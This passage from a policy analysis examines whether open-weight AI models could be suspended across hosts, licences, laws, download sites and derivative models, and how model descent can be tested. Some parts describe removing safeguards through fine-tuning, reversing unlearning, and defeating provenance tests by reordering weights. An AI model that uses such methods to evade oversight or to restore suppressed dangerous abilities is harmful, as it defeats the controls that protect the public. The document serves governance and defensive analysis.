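Copies also exist on mirrors, which are duplicate download pages, and in torrents. A torrent divides a file into pieces that users pass directly to one another, so no central server holds it. In February 2023, Meta released its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted it as a torrent. Meta used copyright complaints to get some links taken down but could not recall the file. Nobody could pledge to suspend a model on behalf of everyone sharing it by torrent, many of whom are anonymous.

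| Where the copy is | Who can stop or remove it | What they could promise | What would be left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | To stop serving the model | Copies run by anyone else |
| Managed host | The host | To stop serving the model | Other hosts and self-hosted copies |
| Rented server | The customer and the cloud company | The customer could stop its copies; the cloud company could act on reports | Copies that nobody reports |
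| Download site | The site, for stored files only | To stop offering the file and exact duplicates | Every copy already downloaded |
| Company's own server | The company | To stop its own copies | Companies that do not sign |
| Home machine | The owner | To stop one copy | Nearly all other home copies |
| Mirrors and torrents | Each person who stores the file | To delete one copy | The file, as long as one person shares it |

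### How many copies there are

Nobody has counted the running copies of open models. The available figures measure downloads, servers visible from the internet, and use on certain services.

Hugging Face holds more than 3 million models and has over 18 million users, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. By July 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

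As with gpt-oss-120b, download counts are a poor guide to how many copies are running. Hugging Face counts requests for certain model files, such as the configuration file, so a program that checks hourly for a new version could add about 720 downloads a month while running a single copy. Many people also download a model, try it briefly and never use it again.

Published figures for managed hosts, like the token shares on Vercel's gateway, measure use rather than the number of copies, and a busy host may run the same model on hundreds of chips. According to National Law Review, Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026. Use is arguably the better measure for a suspension, because persuading one large host to stop could end more use than persuading a thousand hobbyists.

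The best count of self-hosted models comes from *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research team SentinelLABS and Censys, which scans the internet for connected machines. Ollama, a popular program for running open models, accepts requests only from the machine it is on by default, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. The researchers scanned for Ollama servers open in this way over 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries.

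Most of these servers were available only some of the time. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, while the 13% they saw more than 100 times made up nearly 76% of all sightings. That 13%, about 23,000 servers, is a better estimate of how many people were running a lasting public service, whether or not they meant to. About 5,000 of those 23,000 servers were highly capable and online 87% of the time on average.

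The study also helps show how many of these servers a pledge could reach. Large cloud companies hosted 32%, or about 56,000. Another 32% were on telecom and residential networks, and the researchers could not classify 16%. The rest were in places such as smaller cloud companies and universities. SentinelLABS point out that cloud companies can disable a customer's server or revoke its credentials, while often nobody can do that to a machine in a home or with a small hosting company. So even if every large cloud company joined a pledge and found every copy on its servers, about two-thirds of the visible machines would keep running. However, the cloud machines probably account for more than a third of the activity, because home machines tended to run intermittently.

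The scan missed every Ollama server left on the default setting, which may well be most of them, as well as every model running in a different program and models behind a company firewall. But 175,108 is the total over almost ten months, and far fewer were online at any one time. A home machine may also have been counted more than once if its internet address changed between scans. The true number of self-hosted models could still be many times higher than the study's count, but we can't work out how many times from its data.

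Ollama accepts a command to delete a model, so a stranger who can reach one of these exposed servers without a password can remove the model from it. In most countries, this would be a crime without the owner's consent, though a government might get permission from a court. In 2021, the FBI got a warrant and deleted malicious programs that attackers had left on hundreds of American companies' email servers, without asking the owners first. A court might be less willing to approve deleting a model that the owner had installed on purpose, and such a warrant would not cover servers abroad.

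The visible servers mostly ran small models, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the leading families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. The open models that could replace a suspended closed model are far more capable and need much more hardware. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, at reduced precision requires at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $200,000 in early 2025.

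We can make a similar estimate for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes up half a byte, the weights need 1,400 GB of memory. Solaiman and colleagues suggest adding about 20% for running the model, which gives 1,680 GB. An H100 has 80 GB, so K3 would need

1,680 / 80 = 21 chips

At $25,000 each, these would cost about $525,000 before the servers, electricity and staff. Few people have this at home, so the strongest open models run mainly on the machines of managed hosts, cloud companies and large organisations. This means that far fewer parties control them than one would guess from the download counts. This advantage may not last for any given level of ability, because developers keep making smaller models better. Solaiman and colleagues note that a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion parameters can run on a personal computer.

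### What a licence can require

An open-weight developer can't reach the copies other people run, but it does choose the licence terms for its model, and some terms don't allow for a suspension. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the US government had Fable 5 withdrawn, and Lawfare notes that GLM-5.2 came out under the MIT licence. This licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice, and it has no clause for withdrawing that permission.

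OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which states that its copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable. Users can lose their rights by breaking the licence's conditions, and they lose the patent permission if they sue someone for patent infringement over the licensed work. But OpenAI can't withdraw permission from everyone if it finds a danger in the model.

Meta's Llama licences allow Meta to end the agreement if a user breaches it, for example by using the model to develop weapons. The user must then delete the model and stop using it. But a user who has obeyed the terms is not in breach just because a researcher discovers that the model is dangerous, so Meta could not use this clause to suspend the model for everyone.

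The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 came closer to a suspension clause. The licensor reserved the right to restrict prohibited uses "remotely or otherwise", and users agreed to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the licensor had no way to act remotely, because the model was an ordinary file that ran without connecting to any outside server.

A developer could include a suspension clause in the license for its next model. The clause might require users to stop running the model when the developer publishes a notice, to wait for a second notice before restarting, and to pass the same duties on to anyone they give a copy to. It could bind only people who accepted it, and it would not affect models the developer had already published under other terms.

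The clause would be harder to enforce than to write. The developer would first have to find out who was ignoring the notice and could then sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement. The copyright claim is uncertain because courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which a computer sets during training. A lawsuit could also take longer than the suspension. Solaiman and colleagues note that customised licences can be difficult to enforce even when the restrictions are ordinary.

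The developer might also be reluctant to sue its own users. This is a problem for a reciprocal pledge, because the other signatories would depend on that developer to enforce the clause. They could ask for the right to enforce it themselves, which contract law in many countries allows if the contract names them. But a closed developer could then sue the users of a rival's open model, and few companies seem likely to choose a model on those terms when they could have a similar one under the MIT licence.

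Even so, a suspension clause could influence the companies that matter most, managed hosts and large businesses, because they have lawyers and need to protect their assets and reputations. Cooley already advises companies to plan for changes in licence terms or in a model's availability. Many would probably obey a suspension notice without a lawsuit, though someone running a stolen or anonymous copy would ignore it.

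### What the law can reach

A government can impose requirements that a pledge or licence cannot, including on hosts that never agreed to anything. But the main laws and proposals on withdrawing AI models focus on developers, who often do not control the copies.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first hold talks with the provider, and the provider can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

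For AI systems, the Act defines a withdrawal as a measure to stop further supply, and a recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return, removal from service or disablement. If the same meanings apply to models, the developer of a closed model can do both by switching off its European service. An open-weight developer can withdraw its model by taking down its own download page. It can also publish a recall notice and contact any users it knows, which might be enough given the word "aiming", even if most users ignored the notice. A car maker issuing a recall can't force owners to bring in their cars either, but it usually has a register of owners to write to.

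The Act does give national authorities some power over others in the supply chain. They can order the operator of an AI system to withdraw or recall it if it presents a risk. An authority could therefore act against a European company that has built a product on an open model, but it would have to find and examine each product.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, addressed the same difficulty more directly. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which the final bill defined as stopping the training, the model and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Open-weight developers had feared having to guarantee the shutdown of copies in other people's hands, and this phrase removed that duty. It also meant that once a developer published the weights, most copies would have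 fallen outside the requirement.

SB 1047 also covered some hosts. If a customer bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of a large computing cluster would have needed the ability to shut down the resources that customer was using to train or run models. This is close to the definition of control used here, because it places the duty on a company that can stop the machine. However, a customer running a downloaded model on a few dozen chips would have been far below the threshold.

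US export law has treated publication as the point where control ends. In January 2025, the Commerce Department introduced its AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule exempted "published" weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. The release of a new open model could therefore have lifted controls on weaker closed ones. The practical reason for exempting open weights, according to Tech Policy Press, is that nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

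The department stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 but did not rescind it. In November 2026, it formally rescinded the rule by issuing a new one on access to computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

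This rule could make it harder for Moonshot to run K3 for customers from a rented data centre in Malaysia. It would not stop a Malaysian company from downloading K3 and offering the same service itself, if it obtained its chips legally. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Large data centres are one possible chokepoint, but a rule based on a customer's nationality isn't designed to stop a particular model.

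Lawfare reports that US officials were also weighing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Most hosts would probably drop the models rather than accept an unlimited risk. The order would be much broader than a suspension, since it would depend on where a model came from and not on whether anyone had found it dangerous.

In October 2026, China's commerce ministry published a draft rule that would require a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need a licence if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters or was among the world's best. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so K3 would be exempt. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before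 the rule becomes final. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, while the ministry was still taking comments, but there is no evidence that the draft affected the timing.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that running a model covered by the planned curbs overseas would count as an export. China could therefore influence where its developers offer their newest models, but not what foreigners do with weights they have already downloaded.

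### Removing a model from the main download site

A government or a group of developers would probably first try taking the model off Hugging Face. The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024 gives some idea of what would happen.

The company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, and it became one of the most widely used image generators. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, the collection of web images that supplied its training data, included images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible, unless those models had added safety measures. In late August 2024, Runway deleted its page for the model from Hugging Face without a public explanation.

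Programs that fetched the model from that page failed until someone gave them a new address, and links in years of tutorials stopped working. New users could no longer get the model from its original publisher, but volunteers soon put the same files on another Hugging Face page, labelled as a mirror of the deleted one. People who already had the model, or one of the many versions that users had built from it, could keep using their copies.

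This was a weak form of delisting, because Runway removed only its own page and Hugging Face let the mirror stay. Hugging Face went further in 2022, when it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a message board known for racist abuse. Copies continued to circulate on other sites. Solaiman and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, write that removing weights from hosting platforms can limit malicious users' access. This is plausible for people who would give up after a failed search, but neither case shows how many did.

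Delisting works best in the first hours after publication, before many people have the file. A large model's file size also helps a little, because anyone mirroring K3 has to store and upload more than a terabyte, compared with a few gigabytes for Stable Diffusion 1.5. But developers usually discover dangers later than that. By the time a suspension began, the companies most able to run the model would already have a copy.

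In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia, which has its own interests in the matter, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe are likely to examine it, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

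Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, promised at the time that the site would continue to support open-weight models "from every model builder". That makes a general promise to delist suspended models less likely, though the site could still remove a particular file that proves dangerous. Nvidia also sells the chips people use to run open models, so it gains when customers run models themselves. But a large public company has more to lose from distributing a model that contributes to a disaster. If Nvidia's rivals stopped using the site, as The Indian Express suggests they might, models would be spread over more sites and a promise from Hugging Face would be less effective.

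### Whether stopping only the hosts is worthwhile

The futility argument is that restricting published models is pointless. Just Security, for example, argues that export controls on open-source models would be porous and ineffective. The Ollama scan supports part of this view, and SentinelLABS concludes that no centralised action could turn off the servers it found.

No one can eliminate a published model, but a suspension could still be useful. MacCarthy expects that outlawing a dangerous open model would drive it underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies. These companies, which need a reliable supplier and a legal product, account for most of the business that moves from a suspended closed model to open ones.

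The worked example of developers A and B shows how much this could matter. When both suspended, 20 of A's 100 units of business moved to open models, and A gained 30 units overall. Suppose that 16 of those 20 would go to managed hosts and 4 to customers' own machines. Now suppose that hosts with three-quarters of the managed business agree to suspend comparable open models, and so turn away 12 units. If half of these find another host and half stop, displacement falls from 20 units to 14. A's gain is then

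150 − 60 − 300 × 0.14 = 48

These numbers are also invented, but they show that a pledge among hosts could considerably reduce what closed developers lose in a suspension while leaving most of the displaced use in place.

The same measure would do less against deliberate attackers. If a host drops a model, they can look for another host or run a smaller model at home. SentinelLABS warns that criminals can also send work to other people's exposed Ollama servers, leaving the owners to pay for the electricity. Those servers mostly run small models, so an attacker who needed something like K3 would still have to rent or steal a lot of computing power. Losing the commercial hosts could delay such an attacker, at least until smaller models became good enough.

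MacCarthy thinks the real gap is hosts and customers outside American jurisdiction, and he proposes cooperating with China to close it. This seems right, since a ban in one country would push hosting to others. Chinese companies develop most of the leading open models and run them for customers at home and abroad, so a pledge that covered only American hosts would send business to Chinese ones.

The hosts would also need a reason to join. They earn money when customers of a suspended closed model switch to an open one they host, and they may see no danger in the open model. A host could reasonably refuse to suspend an open model if the only purpose were to protect closed developers' revenue. Refusing would be much harder to justify if tests showed that the open model had the same fault as the closed one, particularly if the law made the host liable for the consequences.

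## Which modified models count as the same model

A host that promises to suspend an open model has to know which files the promise covers. A pledge that names Llama 2 covers the files Meta published. But other people have trained Llama 2 to write software, shrunk it to fit on a laptop or blended it with other models, then published the results under new names. Some of these versions behave almost exactly like the original, while others have little in common with it.

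A pledge that covered only exact copies of a model would be easy to evade, but one that covered everything built from Llama 2, for example, could shut down harmless products, including versions in which someone had already fixed the problem that prompted the suspension.

Product names don't reliably show how closely two models are related. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so models with different names can be closely related. OpenAI's version numbers may make models seem more closely related than they are. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared models by which obscure facts they get right and which mistakes they share. Its results suggest that GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 came from separate training runs and not from further training of GPT-5, although the method can't rule out that they are heavily changed versions of GPT-5.

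### What each change does to a model

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, but it can change the model's behaviour a great deal. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, warns that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can accidentally erode a model's safeguards.

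An adapter is a small add-on that someone trains without changing the original weights. In the widely used LoRA method, a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. People can share an adapter as a separate file, which contains none of the original weights and does nothing without them, so a pledge would need to cover the original and the adapter running together. People can also add BA to W permanently, which produces an ordinary fine-tuned model.

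Besides quantization, compression includes pruning, which removes weights or whole layers that contribute little. Merging combines the weights of several models, often as a weighted average, so the result has more than one parent model. Casper and colleagues cite research in which pruning, quantization and merging each weakened a model's safeguards.

Continued training trains a finished model for another long stage on new text, which can change the weights much more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Distillation does not have to reuse any weights, because the new model can start from random numbers.

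*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) measured how much of the original model's weights survives most of these changes. It used small language models, with about 30 million parameters, and a score on which 1 means identical weights and 0 means unrelated ones.

| Change to the original | Average similarity of weights |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.999 |
| Adapter added permanently | 0.998 |
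| Brief fine-tuning | 0.980 |
| Pruning of 30–70% of the weights | 0.937 |
| Distillation into a new model | 0.002 |
| None (an independently trained model) | 0.003 |

Distillation made the new model's answers more like the original's, but its weights looked no more related to the original's than an unrelated model's did. Among larger public models, the lowest score for a true descendant was 0.336, for CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on a large amount of code.

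### Four definitions of a derivative

Under the simplest definition, a pledge would cover any model whose weights began as the named model's weights, directly or through intermediate versions. This would wrongly include versions retrained to remove the fault that prompted the suspension, even the developer's own repaired release, and would wrongly omit models that acquired the fault by training on the original's answers. For example, DeepSeek made one of its small R1 models by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on answers from R1. A suspension of Llama 3.1 would cover that model, but a suspension of R1 would not.

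A pledge could instead cover every model whose weights are similar enough to the named model's. This rule wouldn't require knowing a model's history, but it couldn't tell whether a model was derived from the named model or only shares its base. In Thakur and Khoury's test, Meta's chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.995 against the base model, and Vicuna, which an outside group made from the same base, scored 0.996. If Meta had introduced a fault while training the chat version, a similarity rule would probably cover Vicuna too, even though Vicuna never went through that training. With a cut-off of 0.5, the rule would omit CodeLlama even if CodeLlama had inherited a fault from the base.

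Crude measures of similarity are easy to evade. Anyone can reorder the units inside a network's layers without changing its answers. When Thakur and Khoury did this to the chat version of Llama 2, its weight-by-weight similarity to the base model fell by 0.993, almost to zero.

A behavioural definition would cover any model that acts enough like the named one. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found that Amber, which another group had trained from scratch, predicted the next token more like Llama 2 than CodeLlama did, even though CodeLlama was built from Llama 2. A rule based on general resemblance would therefore include Amber before it included CodeLlama.

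Testing for one dangerous ability avoids that mistake, but it can miss an ability that is only suppressed. Some developers use "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, so a copy could pass the test and regain the ability soon afterwards.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered how regulators might use behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as new. Their study for the European Commission's research centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, describes direct comparisons of models' abilities or individual answers, and indirect measures such as how much computing and data went into the change.

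### The European Commission's one-third guideline

The best-known official rule is based on the amount of computing used. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, among other things, to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too only if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes.

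The Commission set a high threshold so that most developers could build on existing models without much paperwork. According to the law firm Freshfields, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the share of computing as a sign of such a change. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and it still judges cases individually.

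A suspension pledge could borrow the fraction and treat a modified model as the same model unless the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger. The rule would still cover a version in which a little fine-tuning had removed the fault, and it would miss a version that still had the fault after a company spent 40% of the original's computing teaching it Japanese.

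The guideline also treats the original developer differently from everyone else. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, further development by the original provider never creates a new model, however much computing it takes. Under a pledge with this rule, a suspension of GLM-5.2 would also cover GLM-5.3. If an outside company had done the same work, the result might have counted as a new model.

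Another provision would be easy to exploit. Freshfields writes that if a company doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would otherwise be ten times higher, so a company that claimed not to know the figure could take its version outside the pledge with a tenth of the computing.

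### A chain of small changes

Many small changes can add up to a large one, which is a problem for any definition with a cut-off. Suppose a pledge names a model whose agents are known to attack outside systems without being told to. The model scores 60 on a hacking test where 50 or more counts as dangerous. Six companies then modify it, each starting from the previous company's version and using 10% as much computing power as it took to train the original.

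Suppose also that each version's weights have a similarity of 0.7 to the previous version's. If the changes are unrelated, the similarities multiply, so the similarity to the original after n steps is 0.7ⁿ. These numbers are invented, but CodeLlama's score of 0.336 shows that such a large drop is realistic. The table shows whether the pledge would still cover each version.

| Step | Descent | Weights (0.5 or more) | Same fault | Hacking score (50 or more) | Computing in this step (up to a third) | Computing in total (up to a third) |
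|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Japanese text | Yes | Yes, 0.70 | Yes | Yes, 60 | Yes, 10% | Yes, 10% |
| 2. Medical text | Yes | No, 0.49 | Yes | Yes, 58 | Yes, 10% | Yes, 20% |
| 3. Training against the fault | Yes | No, 0.34 | No | Yes, 55 | Yes, 10% | Yes, 30% |
| 4. Legal text | Yes | No, 0.24 | No | No, 45 | Yes, 10% | No, 40% |
| 5. Customer service | Yes | No, 0.17 | No | No, 40 | Yes, 10% | No, 50% |
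| 6. Computer security | Yes | No, 0.12 | No | Yes, 65 | Yes, 10% | No, 60% |

The final model has little in common with the original, but a rule based on descent still covers it. The computing rule also covers it if each company counts only its own spending, because none of them comes near a third. A weight rule that compared each version only with the previous one would cover it too, since 0.7 is always above the cut-off. To avoid this, a pledge has to compare each version with the model it names and add up the computing along the chain, although the sixth company may not know what the other five spent.

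The hacking test gives the most useful result in the last row. Coverage ends at step 4, when the model has become worse at hacking, and resumes at step 6, when a company trains it for security work. Under a pledge with this definition, hosts would need to retest a model after each substantial change.

In a shorter chain of this kind, Meta trained Llama 2 further to make CodeLlama, and another group trained CodeLlama further to make Llemma, a model for mathematics. Zhu and colleagues put the added training across both steps at 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of what Llama 2 had used. That total is just over a third, but each step on its own may well have been under a third.

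### Rakuten, Abeja and Sea-Lion

Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes three Asian models built on Chinese ones. In March 2026, the Japanese internet company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, with partial funding from a government programme called Geniac. People who read its configuration files, which describe the model's structure, found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Another Geniac model, by the Japanese company Abeja, is built on Alibaba's Qwen, and so is Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model.

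If a pledge had required the suspension of DeepSeek V3 and its derivatives, DeepSeek could have switched off only its own service. To complete the suspension, Rakuten would have had to switch off Rakuten AI 3.0, and anyone running a downloaded copy of that model would have had to stop it. Each of them would have been bound only if they had signed the pledge or a law applied to them. A pledge limited to derivatives its signatories control, like the shutdown duty in California's SB 1047, would not have required DeepSeek to do anything about Rakuten's model.

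Rakuten's model is clearly a derivative by descent, and probably under the one-third rule too. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so Rakuten would have needed to train the model on about 4.9 trillion more to pass a third, which is far more than companies normally use to adapt a model. Testing would be needed to show whether Rakuten's model shared a particular fault or dangerous ability with V3.

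Qwen is a large family of models, so a pledge to suspend "Qwen" would be too vague to apply to Abeja or Sea-Lion. Their developers would need to know which version had the fault and whether they had started from it. Japan and Singapore, whose governments back these models, might also not agree to suspend a national project because of a problem in an Alibaba model, at least without evidence that their own version was affected.

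Many users of these models presumably don't know which Chinese model theirs is based on, so they could easily have missed a suspension notice that named only DeepSeek V3.

### How to test descent

Rakuten's configuration files revealed the original model, but such files are plain text that anyone can edit. Hugging Face has an optional field where developers can name the model they started from, but nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the site's models state no parent. Investigators therefore need evidence from the weights or the model's answers.

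The test by Zhu and colleagues determines whether two models started from separate sets of random weights. It relies on the fact that the units in a layer have no natural order. In two independently trained models, unit 17 of one has no special connection with unit 17 of the other. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in place, so unit 17 of a derivative still resembles unit 17 of the original. The procedure has four steps:

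1. Take the same weight matrix from the same layer of both models, with one row for each unit.
2. Pair each unit in the first model with one in the second so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
3. Check how closely the pairs follow the original numbering. Related models pair 1 with 1 and 2 with 2, while independent ones pair units at random.
4. Work out the p-value, which is the probability that independent models would follow the numbering this closely by chance, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

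The researchers tried this on 21 public models with the structure of Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. The test found all 69 related pairs, including those with Llemma. The user can set the test's false-alarm rate, provided that the first model was trained in an ordinary way. A p-value cut-off of one in a million produces, on average, one false alarm per million unrelated pairs. The related pairs' p-values fell below even that cut-off. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B.

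Someone can defeat this test by reordering the units after fine-tuning, so the same team made a second test. It pairs the units of the two models twice, each time using a different matrix. A model only works if both matrices keep their units in the same order, so if the models are related, the two pairings agree even after a reordering. The second test also works on models with different structures, and it still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Its p-values are no longer exact, but on 141 unrelated pairs of models they were spread about as evenly as exact ones would be.

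Thakur and Khoury deal with reordering differently. Each block of a network has a matrix W₁ that carries information in and a matrix W₂ that carries it out. If P is a reordering of the units, the matrices become PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ. Their product is then

W₂PᵀPW₁ = W₂W₁

which is the same as before. The method compares these products between models, after removing a part that all trained networks of this type have in common. On public models with Llama 2's structure, it gave scores of at least 0.336 to the three known descendants and at most 0.0004 to seven independent models.

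Despite that huge gap, seven independent models are enough to guarantee only that the chance of a false alarm is at most one in eight. The method also requires both models to have the same number and width of layers. When the researchers tried to hide a relationship in small test networks, they pushed the score down to the cut-off while losing only 1.5% in performance. Hiding it reliably reduced performance by 12%, and a determined evader might accept either loss.

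Neither method shows which of two related models came first, which matters if the fault arose in the later one. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third member of the family to work out the order. The directions from a parent to two of its children usually differ, because developers trained the children for different things. The directions from one child to the parent and to the other child are roughly the same. Across 176 language models, this method picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions, and it put all five fine-tuning chains tested in the correct order. These results were checked against what developers had declared on Hugging Face, which may contain some errors.

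Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that works on a larger scale. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes from a published model's files, instead of about 15 gigabytes for a typical small model, and compares this sample with a library of 37 base models. In a benchmark, it identified the correct parent for all 13 models it was scored on and produced no false positives in 107 comparisons. It has also been used to produce a family tree of 55 models. The tool can estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. For Monarch-7B, whose creator had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%.

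The tool missed a model that its developers had expanded from 32 layers to 48. It raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%. On a site with about 3 million models, even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 3,000 false accusations if each model were compared once.

All these tests require at least some of the suspected model's weights. A company that modifies an open model and offers it only as a service can refuse to hand them over, so investigators can examine only the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that gives two models the same prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. If they agree significantly more often than unrelated models of a similar kind do, they are probably related. When Li and colleagues ran this test on their own collection of models, it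 identified 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

Other tests can narrow a long list of candidate models or use the developer's private records. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that, given 50 candidates including two true relatives, returned a list of about two models that contained both relatives 96% of the time. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses traces of the order in which a model was trained on its documents. This method gives exact results but takes substantial resources to run, and outsiders can check the results only if the original developer discloses at least part of that order.

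Error rates from different tests are hard to compare because researchers disagree about which models count as related. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of the original, while *Stemma* (2026), a test based on models' answers, counts it as related. A pledge that adopted a test would also adopt its definition of a related model.

Developers can make a model easier to identify by putting a watermark in its weights before publication. According to Casper and colleagues, some watermarks are faint patterns that an investigator can find only by examining the weights. Others are unusual responses that the developer trains into the model, which an investigator can look for by prompting it. Watermarks can't help identify models that are already public without one, and they may not survive modification. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of watermarks for image-recognition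 models, which found none that reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning.

The signatories should agree in advance on a test for whether a modified model counts as the same model, and on who will run it, because a dispute over this could easily last longer than a suspension. In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, citing a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights. The correlation between unrelated models is typically 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party was able to repeat the calculation.

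### Which definition suits which trigger

If a flaw in one model triggers the pledge, descent from that model is the best starting point for deciding which modified models count as the same. Tse and colleagues point out that a flaw in a base model can spread to everything built on it. Using descent also lets hosts act quickly, since they can begin with the derivatives whose parent models are already on record.

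But descent should create only a presumption that a model has the flaw. Hosts would suspend a descendant until someone showed that it didn't have the flaw, which would let repaired versions return early. If the flaw arose in later training, as in the example of Llama 2's chat version, the presumption should apply only to models made from that version. The pledge should also let anyone add a model from outside the family by showing that it has the same flaw, because distilled models would otherwise not be covered.

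If a dangerous capability triggers the pledge, a model's ancestry matters much less, because an attacker can use any model that is good enough. The pledge should then cover every model that reaches a set score on a test of that capability. Testers should also try to restore abilities that a developer has suppressed. Casper and colleagues estimate that this may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, but they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing for such tampering before release. Ancestry can still help testers decide which models to test first, since they can't test millions at once.

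The share of the original's computing used to modify a model fits neither trigger well, but it could help decide who pays for the tests. A company that used a third of the original's computing on its own version can presumably afford to test it, but a hobbyist who compressed a model probably can't. The original developer or a large host would therefore have to test the most popular small modifications.

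## Whether running copies can be found and stopped through hardware

Hosts can test the models they know they have, but a suspension would miss every copy that nobody has reported. Searching for the files would not work, because copying a model costs almost nothing and anyone can store a copy anywhere. Chips are easier to track because the best ones are expensive, very few factories can produce them, and each can only be in one place at a time. Every model needs chips to run, so proposals for international agreements on AI rely mostly on controlling chips.

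AI chips are easier to track because their supply chain depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. Three firms produce the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre.

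### Why rules on training miss finished models

Most rules based on computing power apply to training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, now revoked, required companies to report training above 10²⁶ operations, and neither threshold covers inference.

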